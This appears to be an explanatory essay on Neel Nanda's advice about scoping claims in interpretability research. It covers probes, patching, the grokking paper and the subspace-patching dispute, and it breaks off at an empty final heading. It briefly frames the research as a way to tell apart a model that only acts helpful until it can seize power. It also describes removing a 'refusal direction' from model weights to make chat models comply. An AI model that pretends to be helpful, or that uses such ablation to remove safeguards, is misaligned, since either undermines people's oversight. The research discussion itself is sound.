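# Narrow, well-supported claims in interpretability writing

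## Neel Nanda's advice and the research it is written for

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internals to find the procedure that explains its behavior. A neural network is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its adjustable numbers, the weights, automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Engineers can confirm that a language model (a network that continues text piece by piece) answers a question correctly without knowing how it does so.

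Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page for people applying to work with him, he gives a safety reason for the research: a model that is helpful and one that acts helpful until it can seize power may behave alike, but examining their internals might distinguish them. The numbers inside a network have no labels, so any description of what they mean is an interpretation that has to be tested, and some interpretations pass a test and are still wrong. Much of Nanda's published advice is therefore about how much an author may claim, where a claim is a specific statement the author wants readers to believe. He tells authors to claim only what their experiments showed, match each claim's strength to its evidence, and state its limitations.

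### The basic methods

When a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and continues with "Paris", it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word at every layer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often propose that the network stores a concept, such as being in France, along one line in that space, called a direction, or along several, called a subspace.

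A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A researcher would collect activations from many sentences about landmarks, label each with the right city, train the probe on them, and check whether it predicts the city for landmarks that were not in its training data. If it does, the information is present in the activations, but this does not show whether the model uses that information when it writes "Paris".

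Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and saves the activations, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence again with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now continues with "Rome", the replaced activations influence the answer. Repeating the swap at other words and layers shows roughly where the influential activations are. A related test, ablation, removes a component to learn whether it mattered.

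A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to break another network's activations into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that each part has a meaning. One part might be active on text about Paris and almost nowhere else. A person or another model still has to label each part by looking at examples of text where it is active.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, a proposed circuit might contain some components that retrieve the city from the landmark's name, others that copy it to the end of the sentence, and others that make "Paris" the most likely next word. A researcher who proposes a circuit is claiming much more than one who reports a successful probe, and needs correspondingly more evidence.

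Researchers disagree about how well some of these tools suit the networks they are used to study. The case for SAEs rests largely on the difficulty of reading single neurons. One famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, so researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that he and much of the field had misread the early evidence, that ordinary design problems had made the networks behind it look tangled, and that people can now understand most neurons directly. He called the essay a working hypothesis, although its title is unhedged. Nanda disagreed publicly. According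 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. He is objecting to the breadth of the claim, as he has been teaching junior researchers to do with their own work.

### Nanda's texts and their forerunners

Before joining DeepMind, Nanda worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic and then independently. He has also supervised newcomers through MATS, a nonprofit with 631 alumni that runs a 12-week fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 fellows. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and seven colleagues described their team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability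 team priorities update*.

The advice dates mostly from 2025. *How I Think About My Research Process*, published on 26 April, divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and distilling the results. Nanda observes that junior researchers often get stuck early because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, but he considers it normal to have none while still exploring. Distilling has a stricter standard than testing, because a researcher convinced by months of work still has to make the evidence clear to a sceptical outsider. By that stage, Nanda wants the findings compressed into a few "concrete, well-scoped claims".

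*My Research Process*, published a day later, is about habits of mind. Nanda starts from the premise that many research insights will be false by default, and that knowing this is not enough; researchers have to keep looking for other explanations. He estimates that insufficient scepticism makes at least half of papers basically useless. This is an experienced reader's impression, not based on a count, but it explains why the rest of his advice is so strict. A third post in the sequence covers research taste, the judgement used to choose problems and design experiments.

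*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* followed on 12 May 2025 and is Nanda's fullest statement of his views on claims in machine learning (ML) papers. His guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, last updated on 2 September 2025, is for beginners. He advises them to take at most a month to learn the basics, including coding patching and probes themselves and using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that somebody else has trained. They then work for two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, before moving on to longer sprints. He tells them to treat every result as false until they have shown otherwise, and to be most suspicious of the exciting ones. He also has instructions for people who apply to work with him at MATS, which he has revised from cohort to cohort.

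Machine-learning researchers had published similar advice before Nanda's guide. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* in 2018. Farquhar's *How to Write ML Papers* (2024) came out six months before Nanda's guide and refers readers to older guides by Jakob Foerster and by Steinhardt. Farquhar set out to explain how to present research so that it has an impact on its audience, not how to do the research. Nanda covers both, because he thinks an author deciding how to present a claim must ask again whether it is true.

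### One to three claims

Nanda's writing guide advises that a paper should present one to three specific claims and that everything else in it should support them. He reasons that many people see a paper's title, fewer read the abstract, some skim the introduction and figures, and people only occasionally read the whole paper. Those who do will rarely remember more than a few sentences, and if the author hasn't chosen which ones, they may forget the most important finding. He therefore suggests, half-jokingly, giving equal time to the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and all the remaining text together. He bases this argument on his experience supervising more than twenty papers.

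One claim is enough if the evidence for it is strong. If a paper makes several claims, they should share a theme, and the confidence of each should match its evidence, from "we found one example" to "this generally happens".

Nanda applies the scheme to a paper of his own about grokking, the phenomenon in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to solve new ones. The paper's first claim was that he and his co-authors had fully reverse-engineered a tiny network that performs modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They supported it with analyses of the weights and activations and with interventions on the network. They could justify the strong word "fully" because the network was so small and had a single task. The second claim was that the circuit for this arithmetic forms gradually,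 well before the sudden improvement. To support it, they devised measures that track the circuit during training, and these changed early. Nanda concedes that the material was more like two papers held together by a theme.

His other main example is the abstract of *Refusal Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. He and his colleagues found that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend on one direction in the activations, and that removing this direction from the weights makes a model comply. Other researchers had already found directions for other concepts, and some had tried the same for refusal with weaker results. It was also well known that a little further training could remove a model's refusals. Nanda leaves out what others had already shown when he reduces the project to its claims. He says the contribution was that the team studied an unusually interesting concept, found larger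 effects that held across more models than in earlier attempts, and broke the safeguard cheaply with an interpretability tool.

Nanda therefore advises authors to start by compressing the project into a bullet-point list of claims, with the reason each matters and one to three crucial experiments for each. They then check whether the experiments could be flawed, whether the evidence could be true and the claim still false, and how a reader might conclude too much from the evidence. They expand the list only once it passes these checks, first into an outline of the introduction, then an outline of the whole paper, draft figures and finally prose. They get feedback at every step, since a mentor can correct ten bullet points far more easily than eight dense pages.

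The attack has to come early because compressing the research can introduce errors. Nanda warns that the search for a good narrative tempts researchers to ignore results that contradict it. He also accepts that the abstract's sentence announcing the main contribution will lose some nuance. But that sentence is among the few that readers will remember, so a qualification omitted there is in effect lost to most of them. The advice to be brief conflicts here with the advice to be accurate, and Nanda lets the author judge which qualifications must stay.

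### The MATS application

Applicants to Nanda's part of MATS have to do a small research project and write it up. For the cohort that applied by 29 August 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and to send him a write-up with an executive summary. He allowed up to two extra hours for writing the summary. Applicants could use language models freely for both prose and code, because he wanted to see how they would really work, but he promised to reject anything that read like careless machine output.

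Nanda's ideal application taught him something new by stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining clearly what followed. He said he valued qualities including scepticism, truth-seeking, clear writing, technical skill, pragmatism and good taste in problems. He had been blunter about the size of claims for an earlier cohort. In the criteria on MATS's page, he ranked applications that make "a small yet rigorous claim" well above fascinating ones that are wildly overconfident, and suggested that applicants show scepticism by discussing the limits of their evidence and rival hypotheses.

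About 32 applicants could enter a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, starting in January 2026. Each pair would write a paper there, with an hour and a half of Nanda's supervision a week. He reported that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine-learning conference. This is weak evidence for the advice, since he picks these people after watching them do research and many of them might have published without him.

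The next round had the same format. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced a deadline of 23 December 2025, about 32 places in an online phase in February and March, and about eight in the research phase from June to August 2026. *MATS fellow selection*, a statistical analysis of the programme's admissions, treats Nanda's selection as parallel to the central process. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS closed its general application on 6 September 2026. Its central process for empirical research uses standardised tests of research taste and technical skill, and individual mentors often then add their own interviews and work tests.

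### Nanda's own caveats

Nanda says in his writing guide that most of his experience is with interpretability papers. He expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields, but finds it hard to say how much. He also expects many researchers to disagree strongly with important points. He calls the guide an attempt to describe an ideal and doesn't claim to follow the advice himself, especially in blog posts, which he much prefers writing to academic papers.

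Nanda also wrote his advice with truth in mind more than conference acceptance, and he acknowledges that the two don't always coincide. He thinks reviewers favour work that seems novel and shiny, and he cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and compared the decisions, with discouraging results. He admits that he has less reason to worry about acceptance than a student who needs a first publication. He advises his own students to do the best science they can for most of a project and package it for the conference near the end. If the packaging makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo it before posting the work publicly.

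## What a narrow claim is and what evidence it needs

A narrow claim covers only the models, tasks, conditions and comparisons that its authors tested. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* lists it as one of five kinds of claim that need different evidence.

| Kind of claim | What the author asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | X happened at least once | One trustworthy example |
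| Systematic | X generally happens | Tests on a sample as varied as the wording implies, with the exceptions counted |
| Hedged | There is suggestive or compelling evidence for X | Results that favor X over rival explanations, as strongly as the adjective implies |
| Narrow | X is best in situations V and W for goal Y | Tests in V and W against good alternatives, scored by Y |
| Guarantee | X is always true | A proof, or a check of every possible case |

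Nanda includes guarantees only for completeness, and says he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

Most of the five adjust a claim's scope, meaning how many cases it covers, although he presents them all as ways to adjust its confidence. Only hedging changes how sure the author sounds, and authors often hedge when they should narrow. "Our results suggest that language models represent truth" sounds cautious but still covers every language model. "In this model, on these 400 sentences, the probe was right 92% of the time" is narrow, and its author can state it without hedging. Vagueness is a different fault. "Language models have some sensitivity to truth" sounds modest, but it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict it, so no experiment can really support it.

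### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher runs 2,000 short sentences through one chat model, Model M. Half are true, such as "Lyon is in France", and half are false, such as "Lyon is in Peru". She trains a probe to classify sentences as true or false, using the layer 16 activations from 1,600 of them. She tests it on the other 400, which name different cities, and it classifies 368 correctly, or 92%. In her draft abstract, she writes, "We found how language models detect lies."

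The title "How Language Models Detect Lies" claims to explain a procedure, but a probe shows only that information is present. Without "how", the title would claim only that language models detect lies. To justify keeping the word, the writer would have to trace which parts of the network compute whether a sentence is true, and show that altering them changes the model's answers.

"Detect" still implies that the model uses the information, but only her probe has used it. The claim becomes "A probe can detect lies from language models' activations." She could restore the original wording if shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's own verdict on the sentence and shifts of the same size in random directions did not.

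The researcher can write "false statements" but not "lies", because a lie requires a speaker who believes the sentence is false, and these sentences have no speaker. To write "lies", she would need conversations in which some speakers deceive and others are honestly mistaken, and a probe that distinguishes the two.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect false statements about which country a city is in, and tests it only on Model M. She needs to repeat the work on models of several sizes from several developers before she can write "language models" instead of "Model M". She can describe the probe as detecting "false statements" in general only if it also works, without retraining, on history, arithmetic and sentences containing "not".

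She also needs something to compare 92% with. A classifier that sees only the words of each sentence gets 244 of the 400 right (61%). Simply asking Model M whether the sentence is true gets 360 right (90%). Her claim is now:

"A probe on Model M's layer-16 activations correctly classified 92% of 400 new statements about which country a city is in. A classifier that saw only the words was correct on 61%, and the model's own answers, when asked, were correct on 90%."

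She can't add that the probe is better than asking the model. The two methods differed on 52 sentences. The probe was right on 30 of them and the model on 22, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The new sentence is less exciting than the old one but more useful, because an engineer who reads it learns that asking the model works almost as well.

### The rules of evidence

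Asking the model is a baseline, a plausible alternative that someone might use instead. Nanda complains that authors often report decent results for a technique and let readers conclude that it is worth using, when the results show only that it works at all. He thinks interpretability researchers are especially prone to this. The baseline also has to be strong, because people naturally put more effort into their own method. If the researcher had given Model M a careless prompt and it had scored 70%, she would have reported a 22-point advantage that a better prompt could erase.

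Ablations keep researchers from crediting a whole method with the effect of one part. Suppose a researcher improves a probe by combining several layers, adding training sentences and switching to another type of classifier, and accuracy rises to 96%. If she tests only the old and new versions, she can't tell which change helped. Removing the changes one at a time might show that the extra sentences caused the entire gain.

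Randomly chosen examples show whether the striking ones are typical. A researcher might label a sparse autoencoder feature "deception" and print the ten texts that best fit the label, even though most of the texts that activate the feature are about card games. Except for existence proofs, Nanda wants authors to say how they picked their examples and, ideally, to include random ones.

Nanda also asks authors to record which results they predicted and which they interpreted afterwards, because almost any data contains some pattern that looks meaningful in hindsight. A successful prediction is more impressive, but it can come true for the wrong reason, as he learned from his own work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. Nanda had worked out the algorithm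 he expected before the key evidence came in, and he felt very confident when the evidence fitted. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. Nanda says a good experiment should distinguish between competing explanations, and his prediction had not done so.

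Re-implementing a key experiment guards against results caused by a bug. Nanda tries to rewrite such experiments from scratch or get the same evidence another way, and he advises authors to verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning. In the invented example, a bug might have put the test cities into the training data, and an independently written program would probably not repeat the mistake.

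Strict significance thresholds make it less likely that a false hypothesis will pass by luck. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers in many fields accept p < .05. But if someone tests 32 unrelated false hypotheses, there is an 81% chance that at least one will pass that threshold, compared with a 3% chance at p < .001. Nanda recommends being sceptical of any exploratory result that doesn't meet p < .001.

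In the guide, he supports this with figures from psychology, quoting a passage that cites Gordon and colleagues (2021) on 103 attempts to replicate published findings. Of the findings with p ≤ .005, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. These bands don't give separate replication rates for findings below the .001 threshold he recommends, or for those between .01 and .05, where he says central findings usually fail.

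The figures don't show what share of machine-learning results would replicate. Psychologists study people, often in small samples, while a machine-learning researcher can often rerun an experiment on the same model, and Nanda notes that such tests are fairly rare in the field. But in both fields, a result that barely passes after many attempts is often a lucky one. A significant result can also be misinterpreted. Compared with guessing, 368 correct answers out of 400 has a p-value far below .001, but it didn't support the researcher's first headline.

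### Testing the advice on the grokking paper

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a good test of Nanda's advice, because other researchers have been checking and extending the paper since it was published. Nanda and his colleagues wrote in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". In the guide, Nanda describes this as a claim about one specific model.

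That model is a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of the networks behind chatbots. It receives two whole numbers below 113, *a* and *b*, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and his co-authors trained it on 30% of them. They concluded that it places the numbers on a circle and adds angles, in three steps:

1. For a frequency *w*, which is a multiple of 2π/113, it converts the inputs into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
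2. It combines these using the identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At one of the network's frequencies, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At another, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the wrong ones.

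Several kinds of evidence supported the claim. The weights and activations showed regular waves at a few frequencies. A formula built from five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

#### Findings about that network

The network's size made "fully" defensible in 2023, but the word now looks too strong. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier work described the inputs and outputs of the network's main block of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. McCracken and colleagues also say the original paper left this step unexplained. Even the description had exceptions, since only 433 of the 512 neurons closely matched a simple formula with one frequency.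 These gaps make the explanation incomplete but don't refute the algorithm. "We identified the algorithm and confirmed it with ablations" would have been a safe claim.

Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a related design that adds modulo 59, not for Nanda's network itself. They found that the design's neurons together estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. In their main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. They also derived a limit on the error that holds for every input, a kind of guarantee Nanda had never found convincing, but the limit was 48% to 70%.

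Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made a more direct challenge in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the angle-adding circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". In hundreds of trained networks, they found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons look like averages of two points on the circle rather than added angles. If that is true of Nanda's network, part of the second step is wrong, because he and his co-authors reported that two of its attention heads, which move information between positions, help to multiply the waves. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested networks that add modulo 59, with different training settings. Nanda and his co-authors published their code and trained networks, so anyone can test whether the finding holds for his network.

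Yip and colleagues studied networks whose attention is fixed and so can't multiply the inputs, as the angle-adding formula requires. That formula still accounted for 98% of the variation in the scores of their main network, compared with only 86% for the averaging formula. A good fit to the scores, like the 95% that Nanda and his co-authors reported, is therefore weak evidence about how a network computes them.

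The paper's other main claim, that the circuit forms gradually before the sudden improvement, depends less on the answer. Nanda and his co-authors tracked the circuit's formation by removing the five frequencies from the network's output, or keeping only those, at different points in training. Both tests depend on which frequencies matter, not on how the neurons combine them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures of gradual progress. It also notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier points in training. Nanda and his co-authors had stated the matching limitation, that they couldn't predict when the sudden change would happen.

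#### Findings about all such networks

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues refuted the broader claim that networks in general add this way. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock, and concluded that a standard transformer trained to add modulo 59 also used it. When they trained a transformer with its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally, it learned an averaging method, which they called the Pizza. They also trained many one-layer transformers with settings between the two designs, and only 34% of these arranged the numbers in circles at all. These results don't count against the claim about Nanda's network. Their reading of the standard transformer supported that claim until Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the same trained transformer and disagreed.

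*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides another counterexample, in a large language model. It found that Llama-3.1-8B handles problems about cycles, such as months or hours, by first doing ordinary base-10 addition and then converting the sum to the right cycle. The researchers say they can't assume that other models do the same, which is the kind of limit Nanda recommends.

Nanda and his co-authors make a claim in their appendix that covers more than one network but not all networks. They varied the random starting point, the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. They reported that every network that learned the task, and was trained with a rule that steadily shrinks its weights, used "some variation" of the algorithm. This claim is systematic and rests on about two dozen networks, but "some variation" makes it hard to refute. In one of those networks, the formula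 accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.

More recent work supports part of the claim. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained 100 networks of the same size on two-language versions of modular arithmetic, including addition modulo 113. Removing the relevant frequencies cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network. This shows that the networks depend on waves, which both the Clock and the Pizza use. Riemenschneider and Frank call the standard mechanism the Clock and note that other setups may produce other algorithms.

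A claim can also become broader by leaving out detail. McCracken and colleagues argue that the rival accounts all fit one template, in which a network uses a few frequencies to pick out overlapping groups of possible answers and chooses the answer the groups share. This template covers far more networks than the Clock does but describes each one in less detail. It is still precise enough to predict that the number of frequencies will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched their experiments.

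### Are narrow claims too dull?

A reader could object that claims this narrow lead to trivial papers, since few people need to know how well a probe sorts sentences about cities. Nanda partly agrees. He says that stronger statements generally make more interesting papers, and he loses interest in papers whose results he could have predicted. He considers a result novel if it should change the probability a reader assigns to something they care about.

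A narrow result can matter to other researchers. One network that uses the Pizza algorithm is enough to refute a claim that all networks use some other algorithm, and Nanda's study of a tiny network gave other researchers something precise enough to check, extend and dispute. If a claim is accurate but nobody would care about it, the author needs a better experiment, because broader wording adds no evidence. Authors who suspect that a result generalizes can say so in a separate sentence, as a conjecture. Nanda likes to see intuitions that an author can't fully defend, and suggests putting them in an appendix or an accompanying blog post.

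### Can an abstract lose nuance and stay accurate?

The other objection is that Nanda's advice contradicts itself. He warns against overclaiming but accepts a loss of nuance in the abstract's main sentence, and many people read only the abstract.

He would presumably reply that the abstract has other sentences. He suggests following the main claim with a sentence that clarifies it, and stating the standard of evidence at the end, for example by calling the work a preliminary step. His sentence-by-sentence notes on the refusal paper's abstract show how much each sentence can convey.

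A workable rule for choosing which nuance to drop is to cut details whose absence leaves the sentence true and keep any limit whose absence makes it false. The abstract of "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" mostly follows this rule. It omits the five frequencies and the number of neurons, but keeps "small transformers trained on modular addition tasks", which sets the scope. Its mistake is the word "fully" in "fully reverse engineer". Deleting that word would have made the sentence both shorter and more accurate.

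## Claims about mechanisms and findings that prove illusory

Papers about a model's internals often conflate three claims: that a researcher can read a property from the activations, that changing the activations changes the output, and that the network normally uses that property to compute its output. Each claim needs different evidence, and a study can establish either of the first two without establishing the third.

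### What each claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

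If a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as a mention of weapons, that affects both the probed layer's activations and the model's answer.

If a researcher replaces certain activations and the model refuses more often, she can say that replacing them changes how often the model refuses on the prompts she tested. But the model may not normally use those activations to control refusal.

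The claim "this is how the model refuses" is harder to support, and counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, cover only part of it. A counterfactual claim is about a single prompt, for example that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable because the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks, since a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with one change, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But even a correct answer for one prompt doesn't show that the model works the same way on others, or that no other pathway has the same effect.

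*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of the problem of other pathways. A system receives 0 or 1, copies it to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component holds 1. If a researcher disables B, the output is still correct, so A looks like the whole circuit. If she disables A instead, B looks like the whole circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. She can show that both components matter by setting each one to 1 in turn when the input is 0. The output becomes 1 each time, which she wouldn't expect if only the other component affected it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal a parallel pathway.

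Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the methods supported. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs by their usual meaning, but some authors may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works. The figure therefore includes ambiguous wording as well as overclaiming.

### The subspace-patching illusion

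In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching can have the expected effect for an unexpected reason. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction.

Let *d* and *r* be perpendicular unit vectors in a layer's activation space. The value along *d* varies with the feature of interest but doesn't affect later layers. The value along *r* can affect the output but never varies with the feature. A researcher who knows neither fact tests the unit vector *v* = (*d* + *r*)/√2.

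Suppose the activations on inputs A and B differ by 4*d*, and she patches from A into B along *v*:

1. The difference along *v* is 4*d* · *v* = 4/√2 = 2√2.
2. The patch therefore adds 2√2 × *v* = 2*d* + 2*r* to B's activations.
3. Later layers ignore the 2*d*, but the 2*r* changes the output.

Neither input produces that value along *r*, so the output has changed through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Patching along *r* alone would add nothing, because the inputs don't differ there. Patching the whole plane that contains *d* and *r* would add 4*d* and leave the output unchanged. It is thus a warning sign when patching along one direction has an effect but patching a larger subspace that contains it has none.

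There are many directions like *d*. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has a block of 3,072 neurons called an MLP. A matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers before they leave the block, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the network.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something. In one example, the sentence introduces Mary and John, then has John give a bottle of milk, and stops before the recipient's name. Other researchers had already traced how the model produces "Mary". Components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little.

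The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. They trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would eliminate the preference, and a negative figure means it grew.

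| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results match the algebra. Most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and the effect disappears when the patch covers the whole layer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, although the check on its disconnected part is only approximate because later components together read every part of the stream. The team also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that training created it.

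Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT2-XL, a larger model, when they patched it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain the earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact the layer doesn't seem to store. They showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it too can work through a normally unused path.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

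Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that the geometry is common, but regarded it as a fact about how networks represent information, which a good method should find.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument concerns a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. The network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output, so its direction should pass any sensible test. Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, then patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, and they concluded that the test rejects good explanations.

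That result depends on leaving out a rescaling step. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, but the part Wu and colleagues kept is only about 0.45 long. Once rescaled, it gives an output of 5 and passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. The example doesn't show that the test works either. Only one direction affects this network's output, so the supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because a different choice of coordinates would swap them.

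The reply is stronger on the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that, on the original measure, a drop in the model's confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 Small starts from much higher odds, about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name. A 46.7% reduction on that measure would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial change but usually leaves the answer the same.

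They also object that each direction in the Eiffel Tower experiment was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Such a direction might only insert the other answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about DAS when it is used as its developers recommend. The objection doesn't apply to the names experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got nearly the same results: the patch changed the answer in about 4% of cases for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Neither team would say that this MLP is where the model stores the position of the name, but they still disagree about how to describe the effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out and that the patch separates. They find this implausible because it would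 have to happen in almost every MLP between two components that communicate, though their algebra fits both descriptions. An author can still report the effect of the patch, which both teams accept, without claiming that the model normally uses the patched direction.

### Comparisons with randomized networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. This result arose because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

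*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an equivalent for language models. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some summaries of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive (p < .05), and a simple probe predicted this with some accuracy.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, which are individually weak. The researchers say at one point that this correction removes the whole example, but they give no reason to expect it to remove the probe's accuracy. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". That information was already in the sentences, so it would be a mistake to credit the network with computing it.

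The researchers distinguish four failure modes:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the choice of data or a missing correction for many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with components A and B.
- Claim mismatch: the author measures one thing and makes a claim about another, such as reporting a successful probe as evidence of a computation.

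The film-review example involves both estimation error and claim mismatch. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind won't solve it.

One proposal is to compare each result with the results of the same method on randomized copies of the network. If *k* of *B* copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). With 100 copies, the p-value can't fall below .0099. Meeting Nanda's p < .001 threshold would take at least 1,000 copies.

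In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did show an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized copies only in the middle layers.

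Comparing a trained model with a randomized one can also support a claim. Researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For comparison, they kept the model's word embeddings but randomized the layers that process them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so training had made location easier to predict from the activations.

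### An algorithm that passed its tests

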